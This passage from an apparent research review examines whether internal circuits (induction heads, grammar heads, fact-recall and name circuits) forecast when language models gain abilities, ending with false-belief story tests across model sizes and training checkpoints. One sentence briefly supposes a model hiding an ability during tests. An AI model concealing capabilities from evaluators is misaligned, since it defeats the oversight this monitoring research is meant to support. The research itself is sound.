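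The third test matters because Howe found the proportion by looking back over finished runs. In this test, the events came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time, well inside the interval. But at the 95 per cent confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a rule that works only 55 per cent of the time. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at this point in training. Howe suspects that other patterns in the data compete with copying to shape the model's weights, but has not tested this.

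### A language built to cause false alarms

The first blocked runs were an easy test because previous-token heads were useful only for copying in that language, while in real text they have many uses. Howe therefore built a second kind of language in which the next token depended on both the current token and the previous one, so that a previous-token head helped the model even when there was nothing to copy.

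The original alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although none of those models could learn to copy. The detector had correctly measured a real circuit component, but the component had formed for another reason.

Howe had already specified a fix, raising the alarm only if the same evaluation showed both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. The copying condition was not reliable by itself either, since it briefly gave a false alarm in two of the ten runs where the ability did arrive. Together, the two conditions gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. They put the ten successful runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

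The best signal in the harder language was therefore partly behavioural. It combined an internal measurement showing that the necessary component was in place with a behavioural measurement showing that the model had begun to use it for copying. For an ability that a model might hide during tests, the behavioural measurement would be the less reliable of the two.

Howe reports no false alarms from the combined signal in 33 blocked runs, counting both kinds. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, and this estimate applies only to languages like these two. Howe also had to discard two earlier designs for the harder language. One was impossible to learn, so training put no pressure on the model to form previous-token heads. The other contained so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended.

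### Checks on public models

The order of events is the same in larger models trained on real text. Howe examined five series of checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was 0.019 and the models gained almost nothing from repetition. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the gain from repetition was 9.7 nats. In four of the five series, the alarm based on the previous-token score came before the best possible alarm based on loss.

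Two generations of OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed the same order:

| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Gain from repetition | Next checkpoint, ability present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

These checks show that the circuit forms before the ability, but not how long before. In OLMo 2, the ability could have appeared at any point in a stretch of 20 billion tokens. All five Pythia series gained the ability at the same checkpoint, as expected from Aoyama and colleagues' formula for models with the same batch and context sizes. We therefore can't use them to test whether the signal predicts differences between individual runs.

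A second project, *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), made forecasts from the previous-token head. It fixed its formula before measuring six new models and predicted when induction would arrive in all six to within 25 per cent, with a median error of 5 per cent. It also found that the length of a warning depends on how the ability is defined. In-context learning on ordinary text improved at about the same time as the circuit formed, while exact copying took about 1.27 times as long to arrive.

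*The Kinetics of Training* also describes a possible behavioural warning. Before the circuit formed, models scored consistently below chance on multiple-choice tests. This resembles the early decline on hard questions that Wu and Lo found across model sizes. An experiment on whether the forming circuit caused the low scores was inconclusive.

### Heads that fade or take on another role

The heads that first give a model an ability may not be the ones that provide it later. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of three models, each using about a billion parameters at a time. Only about a third of the heads in the circuit when it formed were also in the final set. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Some fading heads became attention sinks, which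 attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains.

Xu also tested a more general signal, the number of independent directions over which a head's output spreads. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, but the head did not count as an induction head until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. Much of this apparent twelvefold lead may reflect missing checkpoints, because the only one in between was at 1.07 billion tokens and Howe's Pythia models could all copy by about 2.1 billion. The signal also rises in attention sinks and other specialised heads, so it indicates that a head is specialising but not what for.

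Other induction heads later develop a more abstract function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which identify the task shown by a prompt's worked examples, such as translating words into French, and encode it as a list of numbers that the rest of the model can use. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none turned into induction heads.

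In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads harmed learning from worked examples little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads harmed it much more. But induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, at least in models above about 345 million parameters. Researchers had been calling two different abilities "in-context learning", and induction heads were a much better guide to the one Olsson and colleagues measured than to learning from worked examples.

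Induction heads appeared some 15,000 steps before function-vector heads, but they gave less warning than this gap suggests, because accuracy on worked examples began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt also did not test whether function-vector heads could form without induction heads.

An ability can decline after it appears. In the smallest Pythia model, Howe saw the induction score fall from 0.93 to 0.36 by the 67-billion-token point in training. A monitor should therefore search all the heads for the function being tracked at every checkpoint, instead of following the heads that performed it first.

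### What the forecasts change

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. They say these signals need testing on future outcomes before anyone can rely on them, and that this work remains underdeveloped for the abilities most important to safety.

Howe's blind tests are an exception to the first part of that judgement. They show that an internal signal can predict when an ability will appear in a particular run, with a stated margin of error and a measured false-alarm rate. The comparison with training loss also shows that an internal signal can give much earlier warning than a good external one. These results make it harder to argue that the timing of sudden abilities is unpredictable in principle.

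The second part of the judgement is still correct. Howe forecast one ability in two-layer models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. One person designed the experiments, ran them and kept the public record of predictions, and no outside body held a copy. *The Kinetics of Training* adds support from other models, but it forecasts the same ability from the same precursor.

Both projects also had a head start, because Olsson and colleagues and earlier researchers had already worked out which component comes first. Even then, the component alone was an unreliable warning sign once it had another use. Belief tracking probably relies on many components with other uses, such as those that track who is who in a story, so such false alarms are likely to be a serious problem.

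A developer training a large model also usually has only one full-sized run, so it can't learn from earlier runs how long after the warning the ability tends to appear. If the proportion Howe found held for an ability that takes 60 days of training to appear, the warning would come about nine days ahead, but there is no evidence yet that it holds for any other ability.

Howe thinks the collection of blocked runs is the most useful thing for developers to copy. Making such runs for belief tracking could mean removing text in which people are mistaken, misled or unaware of something, which would take out much of fiction, news and ordinary conversation. A model trained on the rest would differ in so many other ways that developers might learn little about belief tracking if it didn't set off an alarm.

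## Circuits for grammar, facts and names across training and model size

Most language skills have more parts than copying repeated text does. To follow a story, a model must work out which words belong together, recall facts about people and places, and keep track of who is who. A monitor for any of these skills needs an internal structure that forms before the skill does, and a circuit that stays recognisable later in training and in larger models.

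### Grammar: heads that link related words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for such a structure in BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads each specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the link between a noun and its adjective or between a verb and its object.

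To measure this structure, the researchers used newspaper articles in which annotators had marked the grammatical relations. For each type of relation, they chose the best head and counted how often its strongest attention linked a word to the right partner. They measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, patients respect "themselves" in one sentence and "himself" in the other. The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

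Chen and colleagues trained three copies of BERT with different random seeds and dated each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve:

bend at step t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score goes from 20 to 22 and then to 40, the bend at the middle point is 18 − 2 = 16.

In every run, the structure score jumped and levelled off before the grammar score started to climb. Both changes happened during a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the structure score rose less than about 10,000 steps before the grammar score. Continuous versions of the two scores also showed both jumps, so coarse scoring did not create them.

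This is the right order for an early warning, but the formula uses later scores, so it can date a bend only in hindsight. The loss also began to fall steeply as the structure formed, so someone watching only the loss would have known just as early that something was changing, though not that it was grammar.

### Suppressing the structure

To test whether the skill depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective to discourage or encourage it:

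new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

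When the penalty stayed on throughout training, the grammar score never rose suddenly. When the researchers removed the penalty early enough for the structure to form, the score rose after the structure formed, even though it formed at a different time than in ordinary runs. This is much better evidence that grammar depends on the structure than the order of events in ordinary runs, though the penalty could also have affected something closely tied to the structure.

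But the penalised model still scored 67 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. It seems to have relied more on distant words, and its loss began a separate fall at about step 6,000. A warning system that only checked for the grammatical heads would have missed that this model learned a good deal of grammar by another method.

The amount of structure in a model is also a poor guide to its skill. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the structure score and either grammatical ability or loss. One possible reason is that the structure only has to pass a threshold. When they rewarded the structure, grammatical ability began to improve before the structure score had levelled off.

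### Facts: a circuit that forms on a plateau

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six facts, such as a birthplace, an employer and a university subject. The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for each type of fact. For each person, they held back five of these patterns for testing, so the model could not pass by remembering a sentence.

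The researchers had designed the data, so they could calculate the lowest loss a model could reach without learning anything about individuals. Birthplaces came from a list of 800 cities. A model that has learned the list but nothing about the person can give the right city a probability of only 1 in 800, which is a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7 nats. The average across all six types of fact is about 6.8 nats. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

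The model quickly reached this baseline, then plateaued before it began to tell individual people apart. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

Earlier research on larger models suggested what the finished circuit would look like:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a person's name at the last word of the name.
2. Feed-forward blocks use the full name to look up stored facts.
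3. A late attention layer selects the fact that the sentence calls for and passes it to the position where the model must predict it.

To find out when the attention part of this circuit formed, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies. The new model learned faster when the copy came from later in the plateau. When the copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

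The circuit was therefore growing while the loss on these facts stayed flat. That loss is a continuous score with a sensible baseline, so this experiment meets the condition, drawn from the dispute over sudden jumps, for a useful internal signal.

Zucchet and colleagues also suggest why the attention part has to come first. Until the late layer attends to the name, an error in predicting a birthplace leads training to adjust how the model processes many irrelevant words, so training can't link facts to names efficiently. They expect similar plateaus in ordinary text wherever a new circuit is the main obstacle to a skill, but they have not tested this.

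A monitor would still have trouble interpreting the signal. Attention to names first fell, because the model was learning to look at the words that indicate the type of fact, and then rose throughout the plateau. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained model. The heads that gather the parts of a name formed within a few hundred steps, but Zucchet and colleagues suspect they formed so early because a name also helped the model predict which sentence pattern would come next. Howe's previous-token heads caused false alarms for a similar reason.

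The experiment provides no false-alarm rate. The length of the plateau also depends so strongly on the number of people that a developer could measure it on a few small datasets and predict when it would end on a larger one, without looking inside the model. Plateaus were also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, up to a point.

The circuit can also remain after the model loses the ability. When the researchers further trained a finished model on facts about new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They think the new facts had corrupted the old ones in the feed-forward blocks. Someone monitoring only attention would have seen a working recall circuit and missed the loss.

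### Naming the right person

Researchers have studied one circuit for ordinary language in particular detail. It completes sentences such as "When Anna and Ben reached the station, Anna handed a ticket to". The next word should be "Ben", which the circuit finds by selecting the name that the sentence has not repeated.

| Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | At the second "Anna", detect that this name has appeared before |
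| Inhibition heads | Carry the repeated name and its position to the end of the sentence |
| Name-mover heads | Use this to attend to "Ben" instead of "Anna", then copy "Ben" to the output |
| Copy-suppression heads | Lower the score of an earlier name that the model already favours |

Researchers score the result with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before converting its scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is

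m = logit of "Ben" − logit of "Anna"

If m is 3, the model assigns "Ben" about 20 times the probability of "Anna", because e³ is about 20. To test a group of heads, researchers change the second "Anna" to "Ben", which makes "Anna" the right answer. They then patch those heads' activity from the changed sentence into the model's run on the original and measure how far m falls.

The circuit tracks names but doesn't represent what anyone knows or wants, so a model could complete every such sentence correctly and still be unable to predict what Anna will do.

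### Four tasks in Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this circuit through the training of Pythia models, along with circuits for three other tasks:

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "… Anna handed a ticket to" | Ben |
| Pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |
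| Years | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Verbs | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |

The researchers tested the behaviour of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Each model had trained on 300 billion tokens. To find a circuit, they estimated how much corrupting each connection would worsen the model's answer. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

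Models of very different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. In most of them, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11, formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, in the first 3 per cent of training.

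Larger models learned faster only up to a point. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million model. The smallest model never learned it. As with induction heads, comparing model sizes would give a developer little warning of simple skills like these.

The warning within a training run was also short. Name-mover heads formed during or just before the rise in the name score, and Tigges and colleagues do not report a lead time. Their search method ranks connections by their effect on the answer, and they say the circuits it finds are generally meaningless at checkpoints where the model does the task badly. The method therefore cannot reveal a circuit before the model gains the ability.

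### Heads that change while the method stays

As with induction heads, the heads that perform a given task can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 started moving names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. A successor head in layer 5 faded towards the end of training as another in layer 11 grew stronger. The model's scores on the tasks stayed roughly level.

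Tigges and colleagues therefore tested whether the model still solved the name task by the same steps. They worked out the steps in the finished model, then measured the importance of each link at earlier checkpoints:

importance = effect of disabling the heads that belong to the step ÷ effect of disabling every head that could affect the same point

A value of 70 per cent means that the expected heads account for 70 per cent of the effect. After the circuit formed, these values changed little for the rest of training, even as individual heads joined or left it. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. Values were similarly high in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

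The circuits were similar but not identical across model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, while larger ones did. Circuits in larger models had more parts, but the set of parts tended to be more stable.

### How larger models respond to damage

A circuit can follow the same steps in two models and still behave differently when researchers test it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, switched off the heads that retrieve the right name in six finished Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest of the network partly made up for the loss, so they separated the two effects:

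harm to the answer = contribution lost − repair by the rest of the network

They then compared the models at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name:

| Model | Contribution lost | Repair | Harm to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The small model recovered from all the damage and ended up very slightly better than before, while the large one recovered only about a quarter of what it lost. Much of the difference came from copy-suppression heads. In the small model, these heads normally lowered the correct name's score by 1.1 logits, about a quarter of its final lead over the other name. When the retrieving heads stopped supporting that name, the copy-suppression heads lowered its score less. In the 12-billion-parameter model they normally lowered it by only 0.2 logits, so weaker suppression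 could restore little. Other attention heads also compensated much more in the small model.

This makes ablation even harder to interpret, because a developer who calibrated an ablation test on the small model could misjudge the larger one.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at several training stages in four of the models. In smaller models, the middle layers often favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, and later layers reduced the excess. During training, copy suppression broadly strengthened as this excess grew and sometimes weakened as it shrank. The researchers suspect that suppression develops to correct the excess, but they did not test this by changing either one.

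Their account of these heads conflicts with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's score. The two groups may have measured different heads. Tigges and colleagues analyzed a head's role in the steps only if disabling it made the answer worse, which would exclude any head that mainly lowered the right name's score. The finding that the method stays the same therefore applies most clearly to the parts that help the model answer correctly.

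### Differences between random seeds

Tigges and colleagues had one run of each model size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in all. Models generally started to beat random guessing at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Probes for grammar, word meaning and similar information also started to improve around then, and for most tasks they levelled off by step 10,000.

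The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For models that differed only in their seed, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of answers by chance, this κ means they agree on about 62 per cent. Two runs can therefore gain an ability at the expected time and still fail on different questions, so a monitor that relies on a few test stories could detect the same ability at different times in each run. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

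*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used the new runs to track previous-token heads, the early component of the induction circuit. The heads' attention pattern appeared at about step 1,000 in all four model sizes tested, and slightly earlier in larger models. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score across all seeds and sizes.

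The location was much less predictable. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Trott concludes that calling two circuits "the same" may involve several separate claims: that they do the same job, form at the same time, sit in the same place or connect to the same kinds of parts. The evidence that previous-token heads are the same across runs is strong for timing but weak for location. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the experiment does not establish that they did the same job in every run.

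### Other architectures and training recipes

The shared timetable may be due in large part to how the Pythia models were trained, since all of them used the same batch size and, apart from those with new seeds, the same text in the same order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of the models were transformers, the usual design built around attention heads. Others used Mamba or RWKV, which carry information forward through the text without attention heads.

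All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word was overall, then which words tend to follow the previous one, and later which words follow longer phrases. The researchers also trained the three designs side by side on identical text. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities these models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between designs.

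The phases occurred in a stable order, but their timing varied between models. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models reached them later. Models trained on a different collection of web text generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each step contained only a quarter as much text. A developer therefore could not use the figure of 2 to 8 billion tokens for name-mover heads to predict when these heads would form in another family of models.

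Michaelov and colleagues studied the models' predictions, not their circuits, so the different designs may reach the same phases through different mechanisms. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that a model learning facts still went through its three phases when they replaced attention with a recurrent design, which has no attention heads to monitor.

### When internal information affects the output

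A monitor can also detect information that a model does not yet use. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) test for this at each checkpoint. They break a layer's activity into many candidate components, without assuming that any corresponds to a human concept. They then search for a small weighted selection of components that preserves a chosen target, and run the model with only that selection in place of the original activity.

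They applied this to seven models at eight checkpoints and six layers each. When the target was the activity itself, the typical selection kept 73.0 per cent of the components, counted by weight. When the target was the model's predictions, it kept only 6.6 per cent, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. This smaller selection reproduced almost none of the variation in the activity, doing little better than using the layer's average activity every time.

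Most of the variation inside these models was thus unnecessary for the predictions the researchers tested. A probe might read a property from this unnecessary variation, in which case a rising score would be weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Repeating the intervention at each checkpoint would show when the information starts to affect the output.

Bernas and colleagues tested predictions on general text. The patterns across checkpoints and layers differed between models. To study a particular ability, a developer would have to repeat the method with prompts that require that ability, then check whether the selected components are involved in it.

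### Watching a function instead of a head

A monitor on the layer-4 head that moved names in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would have detected that function after 4 billion tokens and stopped detecting it at 30 billion. The model could still name the right person at that point, and 90 per cent of training remained. In a run with another seed, that head might never have moved names.

A monitor that tracks the function would instead search all the heads at every checkpoint, as it should for induction, then disable the best candidates together to check that they affect the answer. This takes more computation. Searching many heads also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the developer would need blocked runs to set the threshold.

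Such a monitor can still work when different heads take over the same method, but not when the model uses a different method. The penalised BERT model learned some grammar without the usual structure. In Pythia, even the combined score of all the successor heads eventually fell, while performance on the years task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the job, each with a larger effect. Measuring how much the heads change the answer would be safer than counting heads with the right attention pattern, although the repair that Gupta and colleagues found can distort that measure too.

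### The distance to current models

These experiments used small models. The largest one in which Tigges and colleagues traced a whole circuit through training has 2.8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues followed parts of the name circuit through the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and studied the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion, after training. Leading developers generally don't publish the sizes of their current models, but Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 145 times as many as the 2.8-billion model and 34 times as many as the largest Pythia.

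Current models differ from the ones Tigges and colleagues studied in training as well as size. The study covered only pretraining, but current models also go through long further training, much of it by reinforcement learning. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models could learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. A small and a large model might then solve the same problem with different circuits, and a monitor based on the small model would check for the wrong circuit in the large one.

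## False-belief stories: when models begin to follow what a character believes

A model can copy a phrase, recall facts about people and pick out the right name without representing what anyone in a story believes. A test for belief tracking needs a question whose answer depends on a character's belief and differs from the facts. The false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children in the early 1980s, uses such a question. In the original story, a boy called Maxi is at the playground when his mother moves some chocolate. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine, as recounted in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026).

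Researchers have now followed language models' performance on such stories across model sizes and training checkpoints.

### One story in four versions

In one story written for language models, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David comes back and wants to serve it. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word. The right answer is "garage", because David doesn't know that Marta moved the wine.

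The true-belief control changes one fact. David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right answer is "fridge". The researchers also use a second wording that doesn't mention David's thoughts. In another story, for example, the two endings are "John thinks the book is in the" and "John looks for the book in the". The wording should make no difference to the answer:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
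|---|---|---|
| David was out (false belief) | garage | garage |
| David watched (true belief) | fridge | fridge |

To score a model, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two places:

score = log₂ (probability of "garage" / probability of "fridge")

A positive score means the model gives the old place a higher probability than the new one. If it gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the score is about 1.6.

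The full set has 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, or 192 stories. The versions also vary which place comes first in the text and which comes last. David's drink from the fridge makes each place appear twice, so a model can't succeed by counting mentions.

### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave these stories to 41 open models from five families. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning they leaned reliably further towards the old place when the character had missed the move. A model can be sensitive in this way without answering correctly. For example, a model that scores +3 when David is out and +1 when he is watching picks the garage both times.

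The average model answered 56.4 per cent of the stories correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best models, several versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 human participants, who each read one story, were correct 82.7 per cent of the time.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend held, a model about ten times the size of the best one would match people. But size, amount of training text and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) together explained only 44 per cent of the variation between models, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was more accurate than the 32-billion version. A developer could still use the trend as a simple behavioural forecast and check whether an internal signal predicts better, although Trott and colleagues did not test the trend on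 later models.

### A habit tied to the word "thinks"

Suppose a model has learned a single rule. If the last sentence contains "thinks", it names the place where the object started, and otherwise it names the place where the object is now. It ignores who saw what. Its scores would be:

| | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move | 100% | 0% |
| Character saw the move | 0% | 100% |

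Over the whole set it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But on a test made up only of false-belief stories that end with "thinks", it scores 100 per cent. During training, the score on that test would jump suddenly when the model learned the rule. Researchers might find a circuit that formed before the jump, but it would be a precursor of a verbal habit that has nothing to do with tracking beliefs.

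Some real models come close to this. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same 192 stories and found that larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. At the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 correctly answered 45 of the 48 false-belief stories with "thinks", but only 9 of the 48 matching controls, in which the character had watched the move. In the other 39 controls, it named the old place.

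Converting all their OLMo 2 results into the share of stories where the model names the old place helps to separate the habit from any use of the character's knowledge:

| Model size | Wording | Old place named when character missed the move | Old place named when character saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
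| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

A model that ignored the character's knowledge would have a difference of zero, and a perfect model would have 100 points. Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the difference for stories worded with "thinks" falls from 25 points to 13, even though accuracy on the false-belief versions rises from 56 to 94 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 48 stories built from 12 scenarios, so the fall may be chance, but the difference shows no sign of the improvement that the false-belief accuracy suggests.

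The results are more favourable with the other wording, where the difference rises from 4 points to 44 and then 58. Larger models seem to use what the character knows more, but a strong habit hides much of this when the sentence contains "thinks". The difference is therefore a better forecasting target than the false-belief score, and researchers should calculate it separately for each wording.

The four accuracy scores for the 13-billion-parameter model average 64 per cent, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues reported for OLMo 2 models of that size. The two groups calculated word probabilities differently and may have used different checkpoints. Gaps like this make it hard to set a fixed threshold for passing.

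The habit probably comes from how people use "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the shop would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks that Bo went" hints that Alex may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that people show the same bias on these stories, at a strength close to the middle of the range for models. But the character's knowledge affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

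Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether an internal representation of "thinks" could drive a model's answers. They recorded the activity of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the last token of each story, once with "thinks" and once without, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's activity. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model read a scenario they had not used to calculate it.

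Adding the direction to stories without "thinks" made the model more accurate on false-belief stories and less accurate on true-belief ones, as if the word were there. Subtracting it from true-belief stories with "thinks" made the model more accurate. But adding it to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps by disrupting the model's activity more generally.

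Across the 17 models, instruction tuning somewhat weakened the effect of the wording, while further training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it.

### Late in training, and only in larger models

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 models on the same stories to find out when models begin to pass. Pythia models of every size, up to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance throughout training, as did the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, late in the main stage of pretraining.

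Size alone was not enough, since the largest Pythia model is nearly as big as the best OLMo 2 model tested. The main difference was probably the amount of training text, which was about 300 billion tokens for the Pythia models and between 3.9 and 5 trillion for the OLMo 2 models. But the smallest OLMo 2 model was trained on about as much text as the 7-billion-parameter one and still failed, so a model seems to need both enough size and enough training text.

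Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 first scored above chance on false beliefs about 12.5 per cent of the way through training, after which its scores fluctuated. This was before the late improvement in overall accuracy, but still after roughly half a trillion tokens or more, well beyond the point where a Pythia model finishes training. Much of the work on how circuits for names, grammar and copying develop used Pythia checkpoints. Belief tracking does not emerge in those checkpoints, so they can't be used to test whether its emergence is predictable.

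Some of the late improvement in the 13-billion-parameter model also looks like a change in which answer it favours. Towards the end of pretraining, its accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief stories without "thinks" and, at about the same time, fell suddenly on true-belief stories with "thinks". In both cases, the model shifted towards answering with the old place. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints further apart as training went on, so the changes may have been less abrupt than they look.

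The stories without "thinks" are the better test of whether a model uses the character's knowledge. On false-belief stories of this kind, the 13-billion-parameter model was only slightly above chance when the main stage of pretraining ended, but it improved markedly during later training on example answers and human preferences. Monitoring that stopped at the end of pretraining would have missed that improvement.

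### Tracking the scene before tracking beliefs

A reader who loses track of the wine can't work out where David thinks it is. Rivière and colleagues therefore tested whether models learn the facts of the scene first. They kept the stories but replaced the last sentence with one about where the object started, where it ended up, who originally placed it, or who moved it.

In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy on these facts generally improved earlier than accuracy on beliefs and reached a higher level. This was clearest for the two locations, but it also held for who had moved the object. One would expect this order if scene tracking supports belief tracking.

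The details fit less well, because the model could not reliably name the character who had put the object in its original location. In the wine story, that character is David, whose beliefs the model tracked best, but it tended to answer "Marta". The result was the same after the researchers rewrote the questions to differ by only one word.

It also got Marta's own beliefs wrong. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. But when the text ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. It did so more strongly when David had missed the move, as though his false belief had carried over to her. Among the other models tested, only the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters, made the same mistake with "thinks". A model that could infer David's false belief from what he had missed should also have inferred Marta's correctly. Rivière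 and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one coherent ability.

Scene tracking develops before belief tracking, as a warning signal should, but it is probably not specific enough to be a good one. A model needs scene tracking to follow almost any story, so it could easily develop in models that never learn to track beliefs. The Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 could show how often this happens, because they failed the belief stories without any intervention to block belief tracking. But Rivière and colleagues report the order in which the two abilities developed only for the 13-billion-parameter model, and they don't report how many training steps separated them.

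Grammar is an even less informative warning sign. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 scored above 80 per cent on the BLiMP grammar test after only 0.05 per cent of its training, so early that a developer could infer almost nothing from it about when belief tracking would arrive.

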